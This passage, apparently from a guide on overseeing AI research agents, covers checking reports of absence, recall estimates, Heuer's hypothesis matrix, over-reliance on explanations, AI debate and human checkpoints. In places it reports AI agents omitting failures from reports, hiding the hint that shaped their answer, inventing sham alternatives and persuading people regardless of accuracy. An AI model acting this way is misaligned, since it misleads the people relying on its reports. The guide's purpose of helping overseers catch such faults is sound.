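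| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, which often made it trivial. For five of the remaining 13, the agent found solutions in the literature. It worked out another four itself, but people later found earlier solutions to those too.

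At one point the researchers counted nine new solutions. The number fell to five as they and outside experts found earlier work, and to four soon after they published. The last solution removed answered part of problem 935. A reader, Wouter van Doorn, noticed that the question was almost identical to one in problem 367. He had posted the same construction on the same website, in a comment on problem 367's page, about two weeks before the agent ran.

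Other earlier answers were also in unlikely places. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know they had solved an Erdős problem. Another was a question on the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. A 2014 blog post contained most of a third answer. A search for Erdős's name or wording could easily miss all three.

Feng and colleagues report that finding out whether a solution already existed was harder for the experts than checking the proof. Software that verifies proofs can't help, because a valid proof may not be new. The agent's logs showed which pages it had opened, but not whether it had absorbed a solution during training and reproduced it without credit. The researchers call their count of new solutions an upper bound, because someone may still find an earlier one.

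This does not show that most reports of absence are false. The agent solved the easiest problems, which are the most likely to have an unnoticed solution in an old paper. The researchers say these problems were still "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. Drug studies usually name the drugs they test, so a database search should find them more easily than a remark about an unnamed conjecture.

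### How far an empty search should change a belief

An empty search is still evidence, and its strength depends on recall, the share of relevant items in existence that a search finds. If only one study exists, recall is also the chance that the search finds it. After an empty search:

chance that a study exists = (prior × (1 − recall)) ÷ (prior × (1 − recall) + (1 − prior))

Here the prior is the chance, judged before the search, that a study existed. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) uses the same update for prior-art searches, in which someone looks for an earlier document that would invalidate a patent.

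Suppose the hospital's pharmacist thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody has studied the two drugs together. If the search has a recall of 0.8 and finds nothing, that chance falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8%. The table gives the remaining chance for other priors and levels of recall.

| Chance before the search | Recall 0.5 | Recall 0.8 | Recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
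| 30% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |

The bottom row applies if both drugs are so common that somebody has almost certainly studied them together. If the search finds nothing, it probably missed something, and the hospital should ask what went wrong before it believes the result.

If several studies exist, the search has several chances to find one. With three studies and a 50% chance of finding each, it would miss all three 12.5% of the time, so finding nothing would lower a 30% prior that the studies exist to 5%. But this assumes the misses are independent. If all three studies are in Japanese and the agent searched only in English, it will miss them all.

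Repeating an empty search adds little if the second search is likely to miss the same things as the first. If there is a 30% chance that the evidence exists, and each search would find it half the time if it did, two independent empty searches reduce that chance to about 10%. If the second agent uses the same database and search terms as the first, the chance stays close to the 18% that remained after one search. Two different models may also miss the same sources.

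### Estimating what the search missed

An agent can easily claim a recall of 80%, so the hospital needs to measure it. For example, the pharmacist can list 20 published studies of similar drug pairs, hide the list from the agent, and ask it to search for those pairs in the same way. If the agent finds 16 of the studies, its recall is about 80%, although with only 20 studies the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 94%.

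The result will probably overstate how thorough the search was, because the studies a pharmacist can list are likely to be well known and easy to find. A random sample of relevant studies avoids this bias. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) tested picking three relevant studies at random from a collection, then reading through a ranked list until all three had turned up again. On average, this found 99.9% of the relevant studies after reading about half the collection. The hospital can't draw a random sample of studies that nobody has found, but it can at least include some obscure ones, such as conference abstracts and theses.

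Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake, needs no list of known items. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and the share of marked fish in a second catch shows what share of all the fish they caught the first time. The same reasoning works for two searches:

estimated total = (items in search 1 × items in search 2) ÷ items in both

Suppose one search for studies of the blood thinner finds 40 studies, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The first search found 20 of the second search's 30 studies, so its recall is about two thirds. Its 40 studies are therefore about two thirds of the total, so the total is about 60. Together the searches found 50 different studies, so they probably missed about ten. Even if the two searches were independent, chance could easily move the estimate by ten in either direction.

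If both searches miss the same kind of study, the estimate will be too low. Suppose another 40 studies exist only as company reports that neither search could reach. The true total is then 100, but the formula still gives 60. If the searches specialise in different sources, such as English journals for one and Chinese journals for the other, they will have few studies in common and the estimate will be too high.

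When both searches find nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the hospital can't apply it directly to studies of the two drugs together. It has to apply the formula to a broader question that has some answers, such as which drugs interact with the blood thinner, and assume that a study of this particular combination would be about as easy to find as studies on the broader question.

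The agent may also have found the study and wrongly discarded it. Suppose it retrieved 10,000 documents and discarded them all. The pharmacist reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and none is relevant. By the rule of three, if none of *n* random items is relevant, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. Here that is 1%, so the discarded documents could still include up to about 100 relevant ones.

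Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, work out how large a sample needs to be. To rule out *m* or more overlooked items in a pile of *N* with 95% confidence, it is enough to read this many and find nothing:

documents to read = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*m*))

| To rule out, among 10,000 discarded documents | Documents to read |
|---|---|
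| 100 or more relevant ones | about 300 |
| 10 or more | about 2,600 |
| Even one | 9,500 |

The hospital needs the last row, because one overlooked study would make the report wrong. A sample can show that the agent isn't careless, but to be 95% sure that it overlooked nothing, someone would have to read 95% of the documents. Cleverer sampling can't reduce that number by much. The paper proves that any method with a comparable guarantee must read a number of documents roughly proportional to *N* ÷ *m*, even if it chooses each document based on what it has already read.

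The pharmacist has to sample the discarded documents, because checking the accepted ones, no matter how many, doesn't show whether the agent discarded anything relevant. If the sample contains a relevant document and the agent changes its search in response, the pharmacist needs a fresh sample to test the new search, because the agent has already been given the answers for the first one.

A search with a low miss rate can also have poor recall. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of all documents are relevant, and an audit shows that the relevant documents the search missed make up at most 0.5% of the whole collection. The search could therefore have missed as many as half of the relevant documents. None of these audits covers documents that the agent never retrieved.

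### How much current systems find

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on open-web research. It contains 900 questions, many of which require a complete list, such as every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent answered 66% of the questions exactly right, and GPT-5 Pro 65%. About 10% of the Google agent's answers contained nothing correct, and another 14% contained only some of the correct items, so roughly a quarter of its answers missed at least one correct item.

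The models date from 2025, so current agents probably do better. The benchmark's task also differs slightly from the hospital's. Its questions have known answers, so an agent that claims there is no answer fails, and the scores don't show how often a report of absence is true.

In one recorded failure, GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that was supposed to contain all the data for a question about airports, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. If the hospital's agent also can't open a file but leaves that out of its report, the hospital will think the agent read everything.

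A different test suggests that agents can also stop searching too early when a document seems to settle the question. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 questions answerable by combining several records, then added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer. The accuracy of the four strongest models fell by 66 to 88 percentage points, even though all the true records were still there. Agents that accepted the false answer tended to search less. A line in an old review saying that nobody has studied the two drugs together could also end a search early, though the benchmark didn't test claims of absence. The hospital should ask its agent to treat such a line as unconfirmed, note its date, and search for anything published since.

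In medicine, a systematic review tries to gather every study on a question. Software can rank the documents from a database search so that reviewers read the most promising ones first. Fletcher and Stevenson tested ways of deciding when to stop reading, using 135 questions about the accuracy of diagnostic tests. Stopping when new relevant studies became rare meant reading a quarter of the documents and finding 91% of the relevant studies. A more cautious method meant reading 40% and finding 98%. Both figures count only studies that the database search retrieved, so they don't measure how many relevant studies the search missed.

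### Deciding when to stop

Most stopping rules use a recall target, such as finding 70% of the relevant documents. The idea comes from lawsuits, where one side may have to give the other a stated share of its relevant files. It is less suitable when somebody has to make a decision. A patent examiner who finds one earlier description of an invention can reject the application, even if fifty more exist. If the examiner finds nothing, they can't tell whether they have reached 70%, because there may be no earlier descriptions to find.

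Another approach is to stop once further reading is unlikely to change the decision. After its empty search, the hospital believes there is an 8% chance that the study exists. If it reads on and finds the study, it saves $60,000. Suppose each further document costs $5 to read, and that if the study exists, there is a 1% chance that the next document is the one. Then:

expected saving from the next document = 0.08 × 0.01 × $60,000 = $48

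The hospital should keep reading. The documents become less promising further down the ranked list, and once the 1% chance falls to about 0.1%, the expected saving no longer covers the $5. If the hospital stood to lose only $500 by duplicating the study, it should already have stopped.

The rule in Fletcher and Stevenson's work on patents is similar but would end this search too soon. It multiplies the chance of finding the study in the next document, 0.08 × 0.01, by the value of knowing for certain whether the study exists. That value is 0.08 × $60,000, or $4,800, because certainty would usually confirm that the hospital should go ahead. The result is $3.84, which is less than the cost of reading, so the hospital would stop. But this counts the 8% twice, because the hospital saves the full $60,000 if the next document turns out to be the study.

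Even so, their rules generally gave a higher net benefit than recall-based rules on patent searches and medical reviews, under the costs and payoffs they assumed. Other users would have to use their own figures, and a company that risks a lawsuit over a missed patent should search much longer than one that risks only a filing fee.

A single document rarely settles a question when the evidence builds up over many studies. For diagnostic tests, the pair therefore tried stopping once the 95% confidence interval for a test's accuracy lay entirely on one side of a threshold. They asked whether each test detects at least 75% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags fewer than 10% of those who don't (its false positive rate). The table compares this rule with stopping when new studies become rare.

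| Question and stopping rule | Relevant studies found | Documents left unread | Same conclusion as with all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, new studies are rare | 91% | 75% | 98.1% |
| Sensitivity, conclusion is clear | 41.5% | 74% | 92.6% |
| False positives, new studies are rare | 91% | 75% | 99.3% |
| False positives, conclusion is clear | 31% | 85% | 97.0% |

Readers can often reach the right conclusion with less than half the relevant studies. But the new rule for when to stop reading isn't clearly better than the older one. For sensitivity, it saved no more reading and led to the right conclusion less often. Its advantage was that reading continued when the evidence was too mixed to support a conclusion, whereas under the older rule it nearly always stopped.

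A recall of 41.5% may be acceptable when each new study changes an average only slightly, but it is far too low for the hospital's question, because a single missed study would reverse the answer. The hospital can still stop searching if the only studies its agent might have missed are too small to replace the planned study, since finding them wouldn't change its decision.

### What a report of absence should contain

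A bare statement that no study exists gives the hospital nothing to check. A useful report describes the search in enough detail for someone else to repeat it and see where it could have failed.

| Part of the report | Example | How the hospital can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Two medical databases and one trial register, with what each covers | Compare their coverage with the question |
| Queries | The exact search terms, including brand names and older names for both drugs | Look for missing synonyms and run one query again |
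| Dates | Searched on 5 October 2026, for studies published since 1990 | Decide whether to search again before the study starts |
| Languages | English and German | Ask whether doctors in other countries use both drugs |
| Near misses | A study of the blood thinner with an older migraine drug | Check that the agent's definition wasn't too narrow |
| Estimated recall | Found 16 of 20 known studies of similar pairs | Work out the chance that a study still exists |
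| Places not searched | Company reports, theses, and two files that wouldn't open | Decide which are worth a further search |

The near misses deserve the most attention because they show that the search could find studies of roughly the right kind. They also let an expert notice when two differently worded questions are the same, as van Doorn did with problems 367 and 935. If the agent reports no near misses on a subject as heavily studied as blood thinners, its queries were probably too narrow or its access to the databases failed.

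The agent should also word its conclusion to match the search: "We found no study of these two drugs together in three named sources, in English or German, as of 5 October 2026." The hospital can then decide whether that justifies spending $60,000. Before deciding, it could email the maker of the migraine drug, which is the most likely to have an unpublished study.

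## Asking for rejected alternatives and competing hypotheses

A recommendation is easier to judge when it also describes the rejected options. A company considering the Polish market could enter now, wait a year, or license its product to a Polish firm, which would pay a fee to make and sell it. If the AI agent's memo argues only for entering now, the owners can't tell whether that option was far better than the others or barely better, or whether the agent considered licensing at all.

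So they ask for the comparison. The agent defines "strong" demand as at least 7,000 orders a month, enough to pay for the warehouse, and estimates a 60% chance of it. It also estimates the profit over five years.

| Option | Profit if demand is strong | Profit if demand is weak | Expected profit | Best if the chance of strong demand is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter now | €4m | −€2m | €1.6m | above 57% |
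| Wait a year | €2.5m | €0 | €1.5m | 32% to 57% |
| License | €1.2m | €0.6m | €0.96m | below 32% |

Waiting was worth only €100,000 less than entering. The last column is based on the chance of strong demand, *p*, at which two options are worth the same. In millions of euros, entering earns 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and waiting earns 2.5*p*, and these are equal when *p* is 0.57. The owners still can't confirm the 60%, but they only have to judge whether the chance is above 57%. If they think it could as easily be 50%, waiting is the better choice.

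The reasons for rejecting an option are often easier to check than the recommendation. If the agent rejected licensing because it found no suitable partner, an owner who met one at a trade fair last month can quickly correct the agent. If it rejected a year's delay because it assumed a rival would take many of the customers, the sales director may know the rival has no such plans. But the agent can't give reasons for rejecting an option it never thought of, such as serving Polish customers from the company's existing warehouse.

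Conditions matter because the same adviser can help one business and harm another. In a field experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser built on GPT-4. It had no clear effect on average, but owners who had been doing well did better with it and owners who had been doing badly did worse. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a small Kenyan business faces different choices from a company entering Poland, so the result may not reflect the quality of current advice. It does show that an average can hide gains for some businesses and losses for others.

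### Heuer's matrix

The choice between the three options depends on a question of fact, which is whether demand will be strong or weak. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method for such questions. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he describes how analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right, look for information that supports it, and stop when they have enough. They overlook that most of this information would fit other answers too. His method has eight steps:

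1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Remove the items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and keep them in a separate list.
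5. Work down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few decisive items were wrong.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Heuer considers the third step perhaps the most important because it identifies diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that favours one hypothesis over another. He gives the example of a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but is little help in determining the illness.

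As a refinement, he suggests writing a probability in each cell: if this hypothesis were true, how likely would we be to see this evidence? The owners can then update their beliefs with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if demand is strong ÷ chance of the evidence if demand is weak)

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance and odds of 3 mean 75%. The table shows how each item alone would change even odds.

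| Evidence | Chance if demand is strong | Chance if demand is weak | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers said they were interested | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| A trial shipment sold out in a month | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| The largest chain declined to stock the product | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |

Retailers are polite to most suppliers, so their interest doesn't change the odds, even if the memo has ten pages of friendly quotes from them. The other two items multiply the odds by 3 and by 0.5, which turns even odds into 1.5 to 1, or the agent's 60%.

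The sixth step shows the owners that they should check whether the trial shipment sold out only because the shop halved the price. If so, they should drop the shipment from the calculation. The chance of strong demand then falls to 33%, the expected profit from entering now falls to zero, and waiting becomes the best option. Phoning the shop is therefore a more useful way to spend an hour than rereading the memo.

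The multiplication works only if the items are independent once we know whether demand is strong, so two articles about the same survey count as one item. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one in four similar companies had found strong demand in Poland, the owners should start from odds of 1 to 3, and the same evidence would give a 33% probability of strong demand instead of 60%.

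Heuer's own rule for ranking hypotheses is simpler: rely mainly on the evidence against each one, because anyone can make a long list of evidence that fits a reasonable hypothesis. In the Polish case this produces a tie, since the trial shipment counts against weak demand and the chain's refusal counts against strong demand. Heuer says the count gives only a rough ranking, and the analyst must make the decision rather than leave it to the matrix. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, argues more broadly that Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson blame failures of analysis on emotion and psychological bias and ignore errors of logic.

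### What happened when analysts used the matrix

Intelligence agencies taught analysis of competing hypotheses for years with little evidence that it worked. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of training and used the method, while the rest worked however they liked.

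The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and how common each fact was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, the man was most likely a Conda, with a 46% probability. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) and eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%) chose the Conda, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

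With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real improvement of 20 percentage points. But the probabilities the analysts gave for each tribe don't suggest a hidden benefit. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. The trained group's figures were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the untrained group, although chance could explain that gap. Adjusting everyone's figures just enough to add up to 100% helped more than the training did, reducing the average error by about a third.

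The training did help analysts recognise useful evidence. Their ratings of how useful each fact was had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. They lost this advantage when they combined the evidence. Only three of the 25 trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 untrained analysts. Twenty of the trained analysts ended with at least two tribes tied, as the owners would if they counted marks. Only three of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four tribes had ties.

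Defenders of the method can reply that most of the analysts didn't follow it, since only five of the 25 ranked the tribes purely by the evidence against them, as the training required. Dhami and colleagues answer that counting the evidence in favour as well, as most of the others did, is a better rule because it discards less information. They also don't accept that the method would do better on real intelligence problems, where the evidence is vaguer and sometimes deliberately misleading.

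Another defence of the matrix is that it helps a group discuss disagreements without making them personal. There is little evidence for this. In one study, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version, and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) remained in every group. Because every group used the matrix, the study can't show whether it helped.

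Heuer also values the matrix as an audit trail that shows others how the analyst reached a conclusion. Delegators want this benefit most, but nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The owners should therefore recalculate the agent's answer from its table. They should also try other probabilities, because 0.6 and 0.2 are the agent's judgments. If the owners think the trial shipment had a 50% chance of selling out with strong demand and a 30% chance with weak demand, the chance of strong demand falls to about 45%, and they should wait.

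### How explanations affect trust in bad advice

A well-argued recommendation can lead to more over-reliance than a bare one, even though it seems safer because the reader can check the argument. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

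Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with help from an AI. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online participants 76%. Both groups did better on the same questions without an AI suggestion. When the AI gave written reasoning for its wrong answer, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

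In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that AI systems should often give no recommendation. He imagines two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you evidence for and against it. Most AI advice resembles Bluster's, and even an explanation of why other options were rejected usually contains only the evidence against them. Under Miller's proposal, called evaluative AI, the owners would see the case for and against entering, waiting and licensing, then choose themselves. He recommends it for rare and fairly important decisions where a person answers for the result and has time to explore, so it suits the decision about entering Poland.

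Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The AI's prediction was wrong for half the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price level.

| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a correct prediction | Brier score (lower is better) |
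|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the prediction only | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence for every option made the best decisions, and all three groups took about 18 minutes. But the result depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept the same habits with a better AI, the recommendation would lead to fewer of these two errors than evidence for every option once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. That threshold may be lower, because the estimate ignores people who rejected a wrong prediction and then chose another wrong price.

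Evidence can also mislead when it comes without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the true price was high. If the agent has misread the Polish market, the case it writes for each of the three options will probably be misleading.

Doctors and nurses under time pressure may need the AI's recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, a summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI support, but adding a recommendation did. People often reconsidered their first diagnosis when the recommendation contradicted it, whereas those who saw only information may have looked for whatever supported theirs.

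The owners have weeks instead of minutes, but they may already favour one option. If they want to enter Poland, they can read a balanced list and remember only the arguments for entering. They could read the evidence on all three options first and the agent's recommendation afterwards. This would still challenge their preference, but they wouldn't start from the agent's answer.

Listing sources or guiding people to reflect may also help. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw answers with a list of sources relied less on wrong answers and were more confident in their own answers. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection alongside the AI's explanations reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

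### Alternatives invented after the choice

An agent can make a weak recommendation look strong by comparing it with options that nobody would choose. In a memo on whether to enter Poland, it might list "do nothing" and "buy the largest Polish competitor for €200 million". An agent that has already decided to recommend entry can produce such a list in seconds, and the memo will look thorough.

The owners should be suspicious if an option is worse on every measure, if the agent can't say when that option would be the best choice, or if the agent did no research on it. None of these signs is conclusive, since some options are bad. The owners can check the agent's research in its log. If the agent opened 40 pages about entering Poland and none about licensing, the paragraph on licensing is probably a guess.

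The stated reasons may also leave out what determined the choice. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not apply to the owners' agent, but the results show that a sensible explanation can omit the real influence.

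In a business request, the hint might be "We're excited about Poland." To test its effect, the owners can send the same request to a fresh copy of the agent, this time saying they are inclined to license. If the recommendation changes to licensing and the memo still gives only demand as the reason, their stated preference probably affected the recommendation. They should run each version several times, since answers can vary by chance.

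If the figures in favour of waiting are correct, they are a good reason to wait, even if the agent left out something that influenced its choice. But the omission means that the owners can't treat a careful-sounding explanation as evidence that the agent chose carefully.

They can make sham alternatives less likely by asking for the options before the agent chooses one. An agent first lists the possible strategies and the conditions under which each would win, and the owners save the dated list. The agent then researches the strategies and recommends one. If licensing was on the first list but is missing from the memo, the owners can ask what happened to it. This keeps the agent from making up the alternatives after it has chosen, though it may still have had a favourite from the start.

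The owners can also ask a separate agent to argue for the rejected option. It should get the original sources but not the memo, so that it doesn't just answer the memo's points. The agent will produce an argument however poor the option is, so the owners should look for facts that change the comparison. For example, it might find that a year's delay would cost less than the first agent assumed, so that waiting would earn €2.8 million with strong demand instead of €2.5 million. The expected profit from waiting would then rise to €1.68 million, making waiting the better choice. If the agent finds no such facts, that is only modest support for the original choice, because two copies of the same model may overlook the same fact.

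Finally, the owners can write down their own choice and demand estimate before they open the memo. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Miller reports that it slightly reduced over-reliance in experiments but didn't significantly improve task performance, and that participants liked it least. It can also make people too stubborn. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who decided first relied less on the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. The extra step makes sense for a €4 million decision, but people who had to do it for every small choice would soon do it without thinking.

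### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more adversarial method, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges who is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a person could supervise systems that know far more than they do. In the Poland example, one system would argue for entering now and the other for waiting, and each would challenge the other's figures.

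Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one argument for each side didn't help people answer hard questions about a text, but longer exchanges worked better in later studies. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Making the debaters more persuasive generally made the judges more accurate.

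In these debates, each question had an answer in the story, and a debater could quote the passage that supported it. The Polish debate lacks this advantage, because the owners can't look up how many Poles will order the product next year. One agent can usefully show that the other misquoted a haulier's price, but when they disagree about whether a 0.6 should be a 0.4, the owners have no source to check and may side with whichever agent argues better.

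*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, shows how strong that effect could be. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than experts, including world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI was still more persuasive when the experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

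The study measured whether people changed their minds or gave money, so it doesn't show that the AI's claims were false or that its audience ended up with worse beliefs. It also didn't test two AI systems against each other, where their persuasive skills might cancel out. It is more relevant to an owner who discusses doubts about the memo with the agent that wrote it. That agent may persuade the owner whether or not its advice is good. The owner should take the doubts to a second agent and compare the two replies.

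In the preprint, the AI's advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly, and after coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. So the owners can limit each side to 300 words a turn and require a source for every figure, so they have time to open the sources before the next turn. They should also write down their estimate of demand before and after the debate, with the fact that changed it. If the estimate rose from 50% to 65% and nobody can name the fact, they should go back to 50%, which means waiting a year.

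## Dividing open-ended work into stages with human checkpoints

A town council wants to know whether to make its buses free for teenagers. An agent could work on this for a day and return a forty-page report. Or it could stop at planned points, called checkpoints, to show the council's transport officer its plan, sources, outline and draft, and continue only when she has approved each one.

The plan might fit on half a page, so the officer can judge it in ten minutes. If the agent intends to use London as its main comparison, she can point out that London's teenagers have far more buses to choose from, and ask for towns of a similar size. Without this check, she would have to notice the choice of London somewhere in a forty-page report, and the agent would have to redo everything that depended on it, including the passenger forecast, the cost estimate and the recommendation.

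### What the checkpoints save

If each of the four stages has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and the errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

If the officer catches and repairs 70% of the errors at each checkpoint, the chance that a stage leaves an error behind falls to 3%:

chance of at least one remaining error = 1 − 0.97⁴ = 11%

A single review of the final report would work just as well if it also caught 70% of the errors. The case for checkpoints therefore depends on errors being easier to see in a short plan than in a long report. If the officer caught only 30% of the errors in the final report, 25% of reports would still contain at least one.

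Checkpoints also reduce rework. Assuming the four stages take equally long and the agent can redo a faulty stage and everything after it without making new errors, the agent repeats an average of 0.65 stages per report if the officer finds 70% of the errors at the end, but only 0.28 if she finds them at the checkpoints. This difference hardly matters when the agent can rewrite the report in twenty minutes for a few dollars, but it matters a lot when the work takes days.

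Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands the town's contract with the bus company may get the plan, the costs and the conclusion all wrong. Fewer reports then contain errors, but those that do contain several. The officer's oversights can be connected too. If she approves a plan that leaves out 18-year-olds, she probably won't object when the sources and the outline leave them out too.

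Some errors don't show up at any of the four stages. The council became interested in free buses because some teenagers miss school when their families can't afford the fare. The agent takes the question to be how many more teenagers would use the buses. Its plan is a good way to find out, its sources are relevant, and its draft follows from its outline, so the officer approves all four. Nobody notices that the report doesn't mention school attendance until a councillor asks about it. If there is a 10% chance of such an error, the share of reports with something seriously wrong rises from 11% to 20%. Reading the plan more carefully won't help the officer catch it unless she compares the agent's question with the reason the council asked.

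### Where to put them

The clearest place for a checkpoint is just before a step that is hard or impossible to undo. If an agent is about to email a questionnaire to every head teacher in town, it has only one good chance, because few of them will answer a corrected version a week later.

Another place for a checkpoint is where the agent chooses its assumptions. In a report on free travel for teenagers, for example, defining teenagers as people aged 13 to 18 instead of 13 to 17 makes about a fifth more people eligible. The agent makes that choice in a moment and may mention it only in a footnote.

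The officer should also review the work where she knows more than the agent. For example, she may know that the contract with the bus company ends in March and that the next one will pay per passenger, which the agent couldn't learn from a web search. She has no such advantage in formatting references or converting spreadsheets, so the agent doesn't need to stop for her to review those tasks.

| Checkpoint | What the officer sees | What she decides |
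|---|---|---|
| Question | The question in one sentence, with two similar questions the agent could answer instead | Which answer would settle the council's vote |
| Plan | Methods, data and assumptions on half a page | Whether this could show that free buses don't help, and which assumptions to change |
| Sources | The towns chosen for comparison, and those left out, with reasons | Whether the towns are similar enough and whether an important one is missing |
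| Questionnaire | The exact wording and the list of recipients | Whether to send it |
| Outline | Each conclusion in one line, with its evidence and the strongest doubt about it | Whether the evidence supports it, and whether all parts use the same age group |
| Draft | The full report, with every change since the outline marked | Whether it meets the acceptance criteria |

At each checkpoint, she can also send the agent back to an earlier stage or end the project. Without those options, the agent may keep improving a report that it should abandon.

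### How well people find an agent's errors

A checkpoint prevents only the errors that someone finds. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that works in a web browser and shows a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

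In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read the trace. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket still went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The errors were small, but they changed the results. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed it. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

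People also changed their standards as they went along. One got five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". Several added items to their order after seeing the menu. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The officer may likewise want to change the question after seeing the sources. She should be able to, as long as she checks whether the plan still fits.

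The second study tested three ways to summarize a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A written explanation of the answer included links to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and which assumptions it had made. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was right.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
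|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

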